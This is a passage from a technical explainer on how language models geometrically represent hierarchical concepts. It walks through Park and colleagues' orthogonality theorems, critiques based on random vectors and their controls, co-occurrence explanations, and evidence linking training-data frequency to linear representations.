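Let ℓ be a vector of length one that meets this requirement. Adding it to the activation vector changes the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by ℓ · (g(cat) − g(dog)). This change has to be zero, so both words have the same projection onto ℓ. The argument works for any two animal words, and also for any two words that are not animals. Between an animal and a non-animal the change has to be positive, so the animals' shared projection is the larger one. Shifting all token vectors by the same amount does not affect the model's probabilities, so we can choose the origin that puts the non-animals' projection at zero. This gives Theorem 4 of the paper:

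ℓ · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not, with b > 0.

The direction now has a natural length, b, so we can define ℓ_animal as the vector of length b along ℓ. Its dot product with every animal word is b², so dividing by b² gives 1 for animals and 0 for everything else. If the theorem held exactly, "cat" and "dog" would get the same value. Park and colleagues do not expect training to be that exact, but they expect the projections onto ℓ to fall in a narrow band around b for animal words and around zero for other words.

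Once the vectors have lengths, we can subtract one from another. With directions alone, we would not know how much of one to subtract from the other. The difference ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal steers the model from mammals to birds, even though no pairs of words differ only in that respect.

### Categories as polytopes

Park and colleagues define the representation of a category as the convex hull of its members' vectors. For {mammal, bird, fish}, the hull is a triangle with corners ℓ_mammal, ℓ_bird and ℓ_fish. The vector ℓ_bird represents the concept "is a bird", which covers all bird words, rather than any single word.

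The definition applies to any list of concepts, including the researchers' example of {dog, sandwich, running}. For natural categories, they prove that the polytope's corners form a simplex if the options exclude one another and if, for every way of dividing the probability among them, some activation vector produces that division.

When the vectors for mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, we can make "fish" more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird, by moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side. If the vectors lay on one line, any move along it that made "fish" more likely would also change those odds. The same reasoning extends to four or more options.

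Finding a simplex is unsurprising in itself, because three random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never lie on one line. Even {dog, sandwich, running} would probably form a triangle. The theory makes a riskier prediction about angles.

### Right angles in a hierarchy

Theorem 8 of the paper lists four pairs of perpendicular vectors, all under the causal inner product.

| | Perpendicular vectors | Example |
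|---|---|---|
| (a) | A concept, and the step from it to a subordinate concept | animal; mammal − animal |
| (b) | A concept, and the difference between two concepts subordinate to it | animal; bird − mammal |
| (c) | The difference between two concepts, and the difference between two concepts subordinate to one of them | animal − plant; bird − mammal |
| (d) | Two successive steps down a hierarchy | mammal − animal; dog − mammal |

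All four results follow from the requirement that raising "animal" not change the odds of mammal versus bird. In (a), the step from animal to mammal makes mammals more likely relative to other animals. The animal vector must not influence that choice among animals, so it is perpendicular to this step under the causal inner product. Result (a) also means that the dot products of ℓ_animal with ℓ_mammal and with ℓ_bird both equal the squared length of ℓ_animal. The dot product of ℓ_animal with their difference is therefore zero, which gives (b). The plant vector does not affect the choice between mammals and birds either, so (c) follows.

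Result (d) follows from Pythagoras' theorem. By (a), the squared length of any step down the hierarchy is the squared length of the lower vector minus that of the upper one. So the squared lengths of the steps from animal to mammal and from mammal to dog add up to the squared length of the direct step from animal to dog. This happens only if the two steps meet at a right angle.

A hierarchy is a set of polytopes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, the distinction between plants and animals is one direction, the triangle for mammal, bird and fish is perpendicular to it, and the polytope for kinds of mammal is perpendicular to both.

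The right angles between concepts depend more on the choice of inner product than Theorem 4 does. Theorem 4 concerns dot products between a steering direction and token vectors. These dot products stay the same in any coordinates that preserve the model's outputs, but the angles between concepts can change. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's token vectors without whitening them, the right angles disappeared.

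### An example with six words

Suppose the animal words in a vocabulary are "dog", "cat", "horse", "eagle", "robin" and "owl", and that their vectors e₁ to e₆ have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to the vectors of all other words.

For "mammal", the unit vector (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/√3 has a projection of 1/√3 on each of the three mammal words and zero on every other word, as Theorem 4 requires. So b is 1/√3, and giving the vector that length yields

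ℓ_mammal = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3.

The vector ℓ_mammal is the average of the three word vectors, so it is the centre of the triangle they form. It is perpendicular to every edge. For the edge from "dog" to "cat", ℓ_mammal · (e₂ − e₁) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, and the other two edges give the same result. The same method gives ℓ_bird = (e₄ + e₅ + e₆)/3 and ℓ_animal = (e₁ + … + e₆)/6, which is halfway between the mammal and bird vectors.

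Since each eᵢ · eᵢ is 1 and all other products are 0, we can check the four results by multiplying matching coefficients:

(a) ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = (e₁ + … + e₆)/6 · (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ − e₄ − e₅ − e₆)/6 = (3 − 3)/36 = 0

(b) ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal) = (e₁ + … + e₆)/6 · (e₄ + e₅ + e₆ − e₁ − e₂ − e₃)/3 = (3 − 3)/18 = 0

(c) (ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal) · (e₂ − e₁) = (−1 + 1)/3 = 0

(d) (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) · (e₁ − ℓ_mammal) = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ − e₄ − e₅ − e₆)/6 · (2e₁ − e₂ − e₃)/3 = (2 − 1 − 1)/18 = 0

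Steering also works as intended. Adding 12ℓ_animal to an activation vector raises all six animal scores by 2. Each animal becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to "chair", while the odds among the animals stay the same. Adding 6ℓ_mammal raises the three mammal scores by 2 and leaves the bird scores unchanged.

The arithmetic does not depend on what the words mean. "Dog", "eagle" and "owl" would have formed an equally good category, so right angles alone do not show that a model has learned anything about animals.

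### Measurements in Gemma and LLaMA

Park and colleagues tested the theory on WordNet, a database that sorts English words into groups of synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. For each group, they collected its words and those of every group below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept groups with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which left 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups. The model's token vectors have 2,048 dimensions.

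They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. It finds a direction along which the projections of the concept's words have a high average and vary little, then sets the vector's length to that average. The plain average of the word vectors was exact in the six-word example, but in Gemma it gave more widely spread projections.

To check that the vectors were not just fitted to particular words, the researchers estimated them from 70% of each group's words and projected the other 30% onto them. For most noun groups, the average projection was near 1 for the unseen words and near 0 for random words, as Theorem 4 predicts. When the researchers randomly shuffled the token vectors, the average for the unseen words was near 0. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to probe for a broad concept, because a vector estimated from some members of a group also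 picked out others. However, the test used only isolated words, not passages of text.

The angle between each parent vector and the vector from parent to child was also close to 90 degrees, but it was far from 90 degrees when parents were chosen at random. The verb groups gave similar results, as did the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

The researchers then steered Gemma with three contrasts, adding a unit vector each time. The table shows how much the log-odds changed for word pairs that differ in the contrast itself and for pairs that differ in a contrast subordinate to it. Each entry is the mean over all pairs, plus or minus the standard deviation.

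| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change in the subordinate contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A log-odds change of 5.13 makes an animal word about 170 times as likely relative to a plant word. The average effect on reptiles against mammals is almost zero, but the theorem requires zero change for every pair, and a shift of one standard deviation, 1.22, changes the odds for a particular pair by more than a factor of three. In a whitened space, any vector of length one shifts the log-odds of two randomly chosen tokens by 0 ± 1.41, so the animal contrast affects mammals and reptiles much as an unrelated vector would. This agrees with the theory on average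 but not pair by pair. The changes follow directly from the token vectors and are the same in every context, so the experiment did not test how steering affects written text. For this table, the researchers estimated the concept vectors from all the words, including the ones they tested.

In Gemma, sibling concepts had similar vectors, and similarity across the whole noun hierarchy followed distance in WordNet. In the six-word example, by contrast, ℓ_mammal and ℓ_bird are perpendicular. Park and colleagues expected the similarity because siblings share their parent's vector, but the example shows that a shared parent is not enough, since the siblings' other components can cancel it out. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the hierarchical pattern to how often related words appear near each other in text. The similarity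 between related vectors could make it hard for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, to tell "animal", "mammal" and "bird" apart.

### Longer names and earlier layers

The WordNet experiments covered only single-token words and the last layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied entities with longer names, such as "Babe Ruth", in the middle layers. They call their method Linear Hierarchical Encoding.

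Take the prompt "Tokyo is part of", to which the answer is "Japan". The researchers record the child's activation vector s, at the last token of "Tokyo", in one layer. They also record the parent's vector o, averaged over the tokens of its name, in a later layer. They then approximate the model's own computation between the two by a linear map,

o ≈ W s + b.

W is the average, over many examples, of the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in s affect o. Running the map backwards with an approximate inverse, W†, turns each parent into a vector in the space of its children:

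v_Japan = the average of W†(o − b) over places in Japan, rescaled to length one.

The predicted parent of a new entity is the one whose vector has the highest dot product with the entity's activation vector.

They tested four models on hierarchies of locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics, keeping only relations that the model could answer correctly. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the correct parent 75% of the time on average across the five domains. A linear classifier fitted directly to the children's activations did so 55% of the time, even though its training data included part of the test set.

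To test whether the model uses these vectors, Sakata and colleagues steered it by subtracting the true parent's vector and adding another parent's, then checked whether the new parent became more likely than the old one. It did in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. This is a lenient standard, though, and the new parent became the model's top prediction in only 31% of cases. In Qwen3 14B, the vectors identified organisms' parents with 80% accuracy, but steering succeeded only 12% of the time.

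They also asked whether changing a concept's parent changes its more distant ancestors. If steering moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should also place it in Western Europe and in Europe. In one successful case, they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia. When they edited locations this way in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed as intended in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the old and new countries shared a region and continent, the model kept that region and continent about 85% of the time. The continent changed about twice as often as the country, which would be odd if the model worked out the continent from the country, though Sakata and colleagues do not claim that it does.

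A map fitted to one domain often identified parents in another, but steering with it mostly failed. The vectors for different domains occupied different subspaces, although by one measure their overall arrangement was more similar between domains than between a domain and non-hierarchical text. The middle layers therefore represent some information about hierarchies linearly. These experiments did not test whether a parent is perpendicular to the steps below it.

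### Do the right angles survive outside the last layer?

Two studies that measured those angles disagree. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the step from parent to child was roughly perpendicular to the parent across the layers of the models it examined. The average cosine similarity between parent and child was 0.72. If the step is perpendicular, this cosine equals the parent's length divided by the child's. In the six-word example, the cosine between "animal" and "mammal" is 0.71.

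*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) found no such pattern in mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include others. For example, every metric space is a topological space, but not the reverse. Gangloff had a model write up to 90 short texts about each concept and computed vectors from middle-layer activations on those texts. With Park and colleagues' estimator, the vectors for parent concepts were not perpendicular to the differences between their children's vectors and their own.

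The theory's prediction is demanding because unrelated concepts would fail this test. If their vectors p and c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −1/√2, or about −0.71, instead of the predicted 0.

Gangloff's vectors reflected how close two concepts are in the hierarchy, but not which of them includes the other. The models had some of that information, since a probe on their activations could tell whether an object was an instance of a structure. These results may conflict with the WordNet results because the studies collected their data differently. In WordNet, the words for "mammal" are among the words for "animal", whereas Gangloff gave each mathematical concept its own set of texts.

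Context also makes this difficult. The token vectors at the last layer are fixed, and so is any polytope built from them, but in the middle layers the activation vector for "dog" depends on the sentence. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how context moves concepts in 23 models. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into prompts about, for example, the feelings or sensory properties a word brings to mind. They then subtracted each word's activation vector in the neutral prompt from its vector in the other prompts.

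Context distorts a polytope's shape because it moves words partly together and partly in different directions. If every word moved by the same vector, the polytope would shift without changing shape. By Hu and colleagues' measure, the typical movement was at an angle of about 38 to 50 degrees to the average direction, while unrelated movements would be at about 90 degrees. The directions varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones.

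Different models had similar distortions. Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to find words that move similarly to a given word, then averaged those words' movements in Llama 3.1 8B. This predicted the given word's movement in Llama better than the same procedure with shuffled weights. The relations between concepts may therefore be a more stable part of a model's geometry than the concepts' positions. The study did not test whether those relations include the right angles of a hierarchy.

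### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

Park and colleagues define a concept by the words that belong to it, while *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* defines it by its attributes. Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and the points v with v · d ≥ τ form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. "Bird" might be the overlap of "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Adding "can hunt" would give a smaller region inside it for "eagle".

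Like the polytopes of Park and colleagues, these regions have flat boundaries, but they can extend indefinitely because nothing limits how strongly an attribute may be present. The approach has the advantage of giving rules for combining concepts. The "meet" of two concepts has all the attributes of both, and their "join" is the most specific concept that includes both. An ordering in which every pair has a meet and a join is called a lattice.

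The paper's main theorem is that such directions and thresholds produce a lattice. This follows from a standard result about tables that record which objects have which attributes, and it would hold even if the entries were random. The evidence therefore has to come from testing whether the model's geometry matches real attributes and hierarchies.

To test this, the study used five WordNet domains and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which attributes each object has. It averaged last-layer activations over the tokens in each object's name, so it could include multi-token names. It scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of correct attributes that are predicted. Across three models and the five domains, directions from linear discriminant analysis scored 70 to 83%, while random directions scored 45 to 50%.

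Recovering which concept includes which was harder, with scores of 57 to 77%. A simpler method based on averages scored 51 to 67%, and it did better than the main method for plants in Mistral-7B (60.5% versus 57.1%). Scores were usually higher for concrete domains such as animals than for abstract ones such as events, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

The examples of combined concepts are mixed. For the join of "dog" and "wolf", the highest-ranked terms include "predator", "animal" and "canine", which are sensible generalisations. For the meet of "horse" and "zebra", they include "pony", "stallion" and "mare". These are kinds of horse, but the meet should contain only things that are both horses and zebras. The method ranks every candidate by fit, so it returns a list even when almost no candidate belongs on it.

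*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another kind of region, which needs no list of attributes. The unembedding vectors divide the last layer's space into one cell per token, containing the activation vectors for which that token has the highest score. The cell for "queen" is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each other token, in which "queen" scores higher than that token. The paper defines a category as the union of its members' cells. This union can have dents or separate pieces, so a category defined this way may not be a convex polytope.

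## Does the geometry come from language or from high-dimensional space itself?

In the six-word example, "dog", "eagle" and "owl" would have formed as good a category as the three mammals. Real models may have the same problem. Gemma-2B's token vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and in a space that large, right angles and tidy polytopes might appear whatever the words mean. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the main results of Park and colleagues arise this way. Their critique first circulated in 2024, and Park and colleagues responded with a set of controls. Only some of the original claims hold up after this exchange.

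### The same plots from nonsense categories

The critics ran Park and colleagues' code with the same settings on material where they thought it should fail. They began with a list of emotion words from ChatGPT, grouped under broad emotions such as joy and sadness. When they plotted these words the way Park and colleagues had plotted the animals, the words for joy had almost no component along the vector for sadness. The critics had expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, because the two emotions are opposites.

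This is the least convincing of their results, because the theory predicts it. The sadness vector stands for "is a word for sadness", not for a scale from sad to happy, so every other word should have a projection of zero on it, "delight" as much as "chair". Engineers can also steer both ways when opposites are perpendicular, which the critics said was impossible. The difference ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness gives the two groups of words opposite signs, so adding it moves towards joy and subtracting it moves towards sadness.

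The other two experiments are harder to rebut. In one, the critics made up five categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects. The plots showed the same right angles as for animals, and the five category vectors formed a simplex. In the other, they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's token vectors with random ones, and the right angles and polytopes remained. Random vectors contain no information about animals, so the plots alone cannot show that a trained model's vectors contain any.

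### Why random vectors look organised

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If both have length one in n dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to one and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each is 1/n on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√n. This is 0.71 in two dimensions but about 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions, where the angle is typically about 1.3 degrees from a right angle.

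Token vectors are not random and could crowd together in a few directions, but whitening removes any such crowding. It gives the vectors a variance of one in every direction of the 2,048-dimensional space, so their average squared length is 2,048 and a typical length is about 45. A typical token vector extends only about 1 along any given direction, so its cosine with that direction is about 1/45, or 0.022 again. This follows from the definition of whitening, so it holds equally for trained, shuffled and random vectors.

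The same reasoning weakens an older result from Park and colleagues, who found that most of their 27 concept directions in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular and took this as support for the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues point out that whitening can make vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not causally separable. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions would have cosines of about 0.016 anyway. The clusters of related concepts, such as verb forms, are better evidence because chance would not produce them.

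We should also expect almost any list of words to produce a plot in which each category occupies its own corner of a polytope and nothing else falls inside. A set of k points spans a flat region of at most k − 1 dimensions, so five category vectors span four. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a four-dimensional region has no volume, so another random vector has practically no chance of landing in it. Adding more corners would barely raise that chance. The critics cite a theorem about random points in a ball, which says that a new point starts to fall inside the hull of the earlier ones only when there are around 2¹⁰²⁴/2,048 of them, a number with more than 300 digits.

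### Invented categories for the same six words

The critics also gave an algebraic version of their argument, which we can try on the earlier six-word vocabulary. The vectors e₁ to e₆ stand for "dog", "cat", "horse", "eagle", "robin" and "owl", have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Call "dog", "eagle" and "owl" bleggs, and call the other three rubes. Divide the bleggs further into lants ("dog"), nants ("eagle") and blips ("owl"). None of these words means anything. The averaged vectors are

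ℓ_blegg = (e₁ + e₄ + e₆)/3, ℓ_rube = (e₂ + e₃ + e₅)/3, ℓ_lant = e₁, ℓ_nant = e₄,

and ℓ_all, the average of all six, is (e₁ + … + e₆)/6. All four kinds of right angle in Park and colleagues' theorem are present:

(a) ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = (e₁ + e₄ + e₆)/3 · (2e₁ − e₄ − e₆)/3 = (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0

(b) ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_nant − ℓ_lant) = (1 − 1)/3 = 0

(c) (ℓ_blegg − ℓ_rube) · (ℓ_nant − ℓ_lant) = (1 − 1)/3 = 0

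(d) (ℓ_blegg − ℓ_all) · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = (2 − 1 − 1)/18 = 0

The critics' own version of the example used plain sums instead of averages, such as e₁ + e₄ + e₆ for "blegg". That sum points in the right direction but is three times as long as the theory requires. With sums, (b) and (c) still hold, but (a) depends on length and fails, giving 1 − 3 = −2. Averaging fixes this, so the mistake does not affect the argument.

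A vocabulary no larger than the number of dimensions behaves like this example after whitening. Any two of its vectors form the same angle, which is not quite 90 degrees because centring makes the vectors add up to zero. All four results then hold exactly for any consistent set of categories. Gemma has about 125 tokens per dimension, so whitening cannot make its vectors this regular, and the results hold only approximately for invented categories, with errors of around 0.022. By the critics' reasoning, an angle would be impressive only if its deviation from 90 degrees were clearly smaller than that.

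Another way to show that an angle means something is to compare it with the angle from a suitable control, as Park and colleagues did.

### Which claims the controls protect

Most of the controls use shuffled token vectors. Shuffling keeps Gemma's vectors but reassigns them to words at random, so "dog" might get the vector for "Tuesday". The word lists from WordNet stay the same. Any pattern that remains after shuffling comes from the lists or from the overall distribution of the vectors, not from what the model has learned about particular words.

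| Measurement | Real token vectors | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of unseen members onto their category's vector | Near 1 | Near 0 when shuffled |
| Cosine between a parent and the step to its child | Near 0 | Far from 0 with a random parent |
| The same cosine, estimated from all the words | Near 0 | Near 0 when shuffled |
| The same cosine, estimated from separate 70% samples | Near 0 | About −0.2 when shuffled |
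| Similarity between sibling categories | Follows WordNet | Almost none when shuffled |

The random-parent control refutes the crudest form of the critique, that any two vectors would pass the test, but it proves less than it seems to. As noted earlier, unrelated vectors fail because subtracting the parent's vector from the child's leaves a negative component along the parent. Lee and colleagues object that the contrast therefore results merely from the random parent's vector having nonzero length. A true child c and parent p pass only because c · p equals p · p, which means the child's vector includes the parent's as a component. But this may be true simply because every mammal word is also on the animal list.

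Right angles between category vectors can come from high-dimensional space itself. When Park and colleagues used all the words, the right angles remained after shuffling. Suppose a parent category has N words and its child has n of them, with random word vectors that are nearly perpendicular and have squared length d. Let p and c be the averages of the parent's and child's word vectors. Each of the n shared words contributes d/(nN) to the product of the two averages, so c · p ≈ d/N. The parent's product with itself is N · d/N², which is also d/N. So (c − p) · p ≈ 0, which means that the difference between child and parent is nearly perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words are. Park and colleagues illustrate this by putting "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a larger category with "France", "scientist" and "diamond", and their critics agree that arbitrary groupings like this also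 produce right angles.

They responded by reducing the overlap between the lists. They drew a separate random sample of 70% of each category's words and estimated the category's vector from that sample alone, so some words in the "mammal" sample were missing from the "animal" sample. With real token vectors the cosine stayed close to zero, but with shuffled ones it fell to about −0.2, roughly nine times the typical size of a chance cosine. The same happened with successive steps down the hierarchy, from grandparent to parent and from parent to child.

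The figure of −0.2 is about what random vectors should give. For a parent with 100 words and a child with 40, the samples contain 70 and 28 words, with about 20 in both on average. The calculation above then gives c · p = 0.010d and p · p = 0.014d, for a cosine of −0.21. c · p is smaller because only some of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample. So if the words in a category have nothing in common except being on the same list, the right angle disappears when the parent and child words are sampled separately.

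In Gemma it doesn't disappear, so animal words must share a component that averages over different samples capture almost equally well. This is a fact about the trained model, and the objection to the random-parent control doesn't apply to it. The cosine is zero when mammals have, on average, as much of the shared animal component as animals in general. We would already expect that from the first row of the table, where unseen members of a category had projections near 1. The two measurements are therefore largely evidence for the same claim, that a category's words share something that a single vector can capture.

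I think the similarity of siblings is the most informative control in the table. The lists for "mammal" and "bird" have essentially no words in common, so overlap cannot make their vectors similar, and the vectors would be nearly perpendicular by chance. After shuffling, parents and children still had similar vectors because their lists overlapped, but siblings no longer did. This supports the claim that the arrangement of categories reflects meaning, though it is not evidence for right angles.

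None of the controls shows that the simplex comes from language, because shuffled categories would form one too. The controls also don't show that steering towards a general concept leaves the distinctions within it unchanged, which was true in Gemma only on average. Results based on a model's behavior are less open to the critique. When Sakata and colleagues steered models from one parent concept to another, random directions of the same length almost never had the same effect, and high-dimensional geometry does not explain that difference.

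### Words that appear together

The part of the geometry that survives shuffling must come from training on text. Nava and Wyart propose a simple source for it: words that are close together in a hierarchy appear near each other more often. "Tree" and "plant", for example, co-occur more than "tree" and "organism". For two words i and j they use a measure close to

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

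where P(i, j) is the probability of finding both words within the same short window of text. M is zero if the words occur independently and positive if they attract each other. On average it fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. For a small hierarchy of organisms, the fitted curve was 1.967 · e^(−1.235 × distance), so each extra step reduces the measure by about 70%.

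Such a table largely determines the vectors of word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one fixed vector per word from the words around it. The vectors come from the strongest eigenvectors of M, those with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the words that multiplication by M only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The strongest patterns become the principal components of the word vectors, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most.

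Four words are enough to show what this does to a hierarchy. "Flower" and "tree" are siblings under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are siblings under "animal". Siblings are two steps apart, and a plant and an animal are four steps apart. From the fitted curve, M is a = 1.967 for a word with itself, b = 0.166 for siblings and c = 0.014 for the remaining pairs. The eigenvectors are:

| Flower, tree, bird, fish | What the pattern separates | Eigenvalue |
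|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing | a + b + 2c = 2.16 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | Plants from animals | a + b − 2c = 2.11 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | Flower from tree | a − b = 1.80 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | Bird from fish | a − b = 1.80 |

The split between plants and animals is stronger than the finer splits whenever a + b − 2c is greater than a − b, which simplifies to b > c. This only requires siblings to co-occur more often than more distant relatives do. Nava and Wyart prove a general version for binary trees of any depth, including inner nodes such as "plant". As long as co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance in the tree, the leading components separate the broad branches first, then the narrower ones within them.

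They tested this on binary trees of 15 words each, using up to 5,000 trees from WordNet for each root word. They compared the leading components that the fitted curve predicts with those of the actual word vectors. In word2vec, the two sets overlapped far more than they did with shuffled labels, for organisms and for other categories. The token vectors of Gemma-2B gave a similar result with and without whitening, so the whitening objection doesn't apply to this pattern.

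Nava and Wyart then built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test on them, using separate 70% samples. The steps from parent to child were close to perpendicular to the parents, as in Gemma, but not exactly so, even though the artificial data contained no noise. For comparison, they assigned parents at random. This comparison has the weakness that Lee and colleagues identified, but the match between the artificial vectors and Gemma's doesn't depend on it.

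Park and colleagues derived the right angles from requirements on how a concept vector should steer. Nava and Wyart get nearly the same angles without those requirements, and conclude that the organisation may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful. I think their experiments show only that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. Other factors may still contribute in Gemma, whose training is much more complicated than word2vec's. The study also left out words with several meanings, which a language model has to interpret from context.

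The explanation fits Gangloff's puzzling finding that vectors for mathematical concepts record how close two concepts are better than which one includes the other. We might expect this if the vectors come mainly from co-occurrence, which is symmetric, since "owl" appears near "bird" exactly as often as "bird" appears near "owl".

### How training could straighten a concept

Co-occurrence explains where categories lie relative to each other. A further question is why the step from "king" to "queen" should be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" in a network trained to predict the next token. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* studies this in a simplified model of language, in which every token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female, and every context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of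 a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. A context vector stands in for the final activation vector.

Accurate word prediction can by itself produce part of this geometry. Suppose that in each context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of the female word against the male one are the same for every word pair. These log-odds are the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two word vectors. The difference between "queen" and "king" therefore has the same dot product with every such context vector as the difference between "woman" and "man". Within the space those context vectors span, the two differences must be identical, and so parallel. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but that is a strong assumption for ordinary text, where words for rulers, for instance, have more often referred to men.

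The paper's main contribution is to show that training can produce parallel steps even without this condition. In a context that settles gender as female, the correct probability of "king" is zero. A softmax can never output exactly zero. It can only get closer by making the gap between the scores of "queen" and "king" ever larger. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the actual next token, so it continues to push the scores apart. For a fixed pair of contexts, one female and one male, the simplified objective is

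exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀),

where Δ is the step from the male word to the female word, and f₁ and f₀ are the vectors of the female and male contexts. This is the same problem as training a linear classifier to separate f₁ from f₀. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whichever direction reduces the objective fastest, has a known bias here. As Δ grows, it turns towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin.

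In an invented example, let f₁ = (1, 1) and f₀ = (−1, 1). The direction with the widest margin is (1, 0). The step between "king" and "queen" and the step between "man" and "woman" may start at quite different angles, but both turn towards (1, 0) and become parallel in the limit. The objective has many other solutions, but the training method favors this one.

The theorem holds the context vectors fixed, whereas a real model learns them alongside the token vectors. A further result suggests that training both together tends to align the differences between context vectors with the differences between token vectors. The analysis also shows how gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. That may be why the ordinary dot product worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, although even random vectors are usually nearly perpendicular in so many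 dimensions.

In simulations, linear representations appeared even when the researchers chose the dependencies between concepts at random. The paper concludes that linearity is a by-product of learning conditional probabilities, not of a particular architecture. However, its mathematical model assumes that language consists of separate yes-or-no concepts and that a token exists for every combination of them. It gives a reason why such concepts would become directions at the last layer, but not why a language model would divide the world into them.

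### Frequent facts become linear

If training on text produces linear structure, the amount of relevant text should affect that structure. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this on factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Earlier research had found that a linear map could reproduce the model's answer for more than 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for fewer than 30% of stars and their constellations.

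Merullo and colleagues studied 25 relations with more than 10,000 subjects and objects. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject's activation vector in a middle layer to the final vector that produces the answer. Sakata and colleagues later used the same kind of map for hierarchies. Eight examples were enough to fit a map. Merullo and colleagues then used the map to edit the subject's vector and checked whether the answer changed as intended, for instance whether the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument changed from the trumpet to the guitar. The success rate of these edits is the "causality" score.

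They could compare this score with the training data because OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its full training text and saved copies from different stages of training. The researchers searched about two trillion tokens and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. The correlation between these counts and the causality score was 0.82. Counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59) predicted the score less well, so how often the two appear together seems to matter most.

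The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average number of co-occurrences passed a threshold. This was about 1,000 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell. It made no difference when in training a relation reached the threshold. Even the earliest saved copies, after 41 billion tokens, had good linear maps for relations that were frequent enough by then. Some relations below the threshold became linear too.

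The link is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use the quality of the linear maps to estimate roughly how often a term had appeared in the training data. These estimates were much better than those based only on the model's accuracy and the probabilities it assigned. The method also carried over to a model with different training data, so it could be useful for models whose developers keep their data secret.

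Learning a relation well is not enough to make a model represent it linearly. Accuracy did correlate with linearity, which could suggest that models simply learn frequent facts better and that well-learned facts become linear. But Lee and colleagues note that earlier work had found relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive, that a model had learned well but a linear map captured poorly.

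"Linear" also has a looser meaning here than in most of the evidence for concept directions, because a map from countries to capitals is a whole matrix, not one direction. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations and did not test whether frequency matters in the same way for concepts such as deception. If it does, a monitor might have the most trouble with behavior that is rare in the training text. They also did not change the training data to see whether the maps changed with it, so Lee and colleagues treat it as an open question whether co-occurrence causes linearity or only accompanies it. Training two otherwise identical models, one with extra mentions of chosen pairs, would be a direct test.

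## How can a model hold more concepts than it has dimensions?

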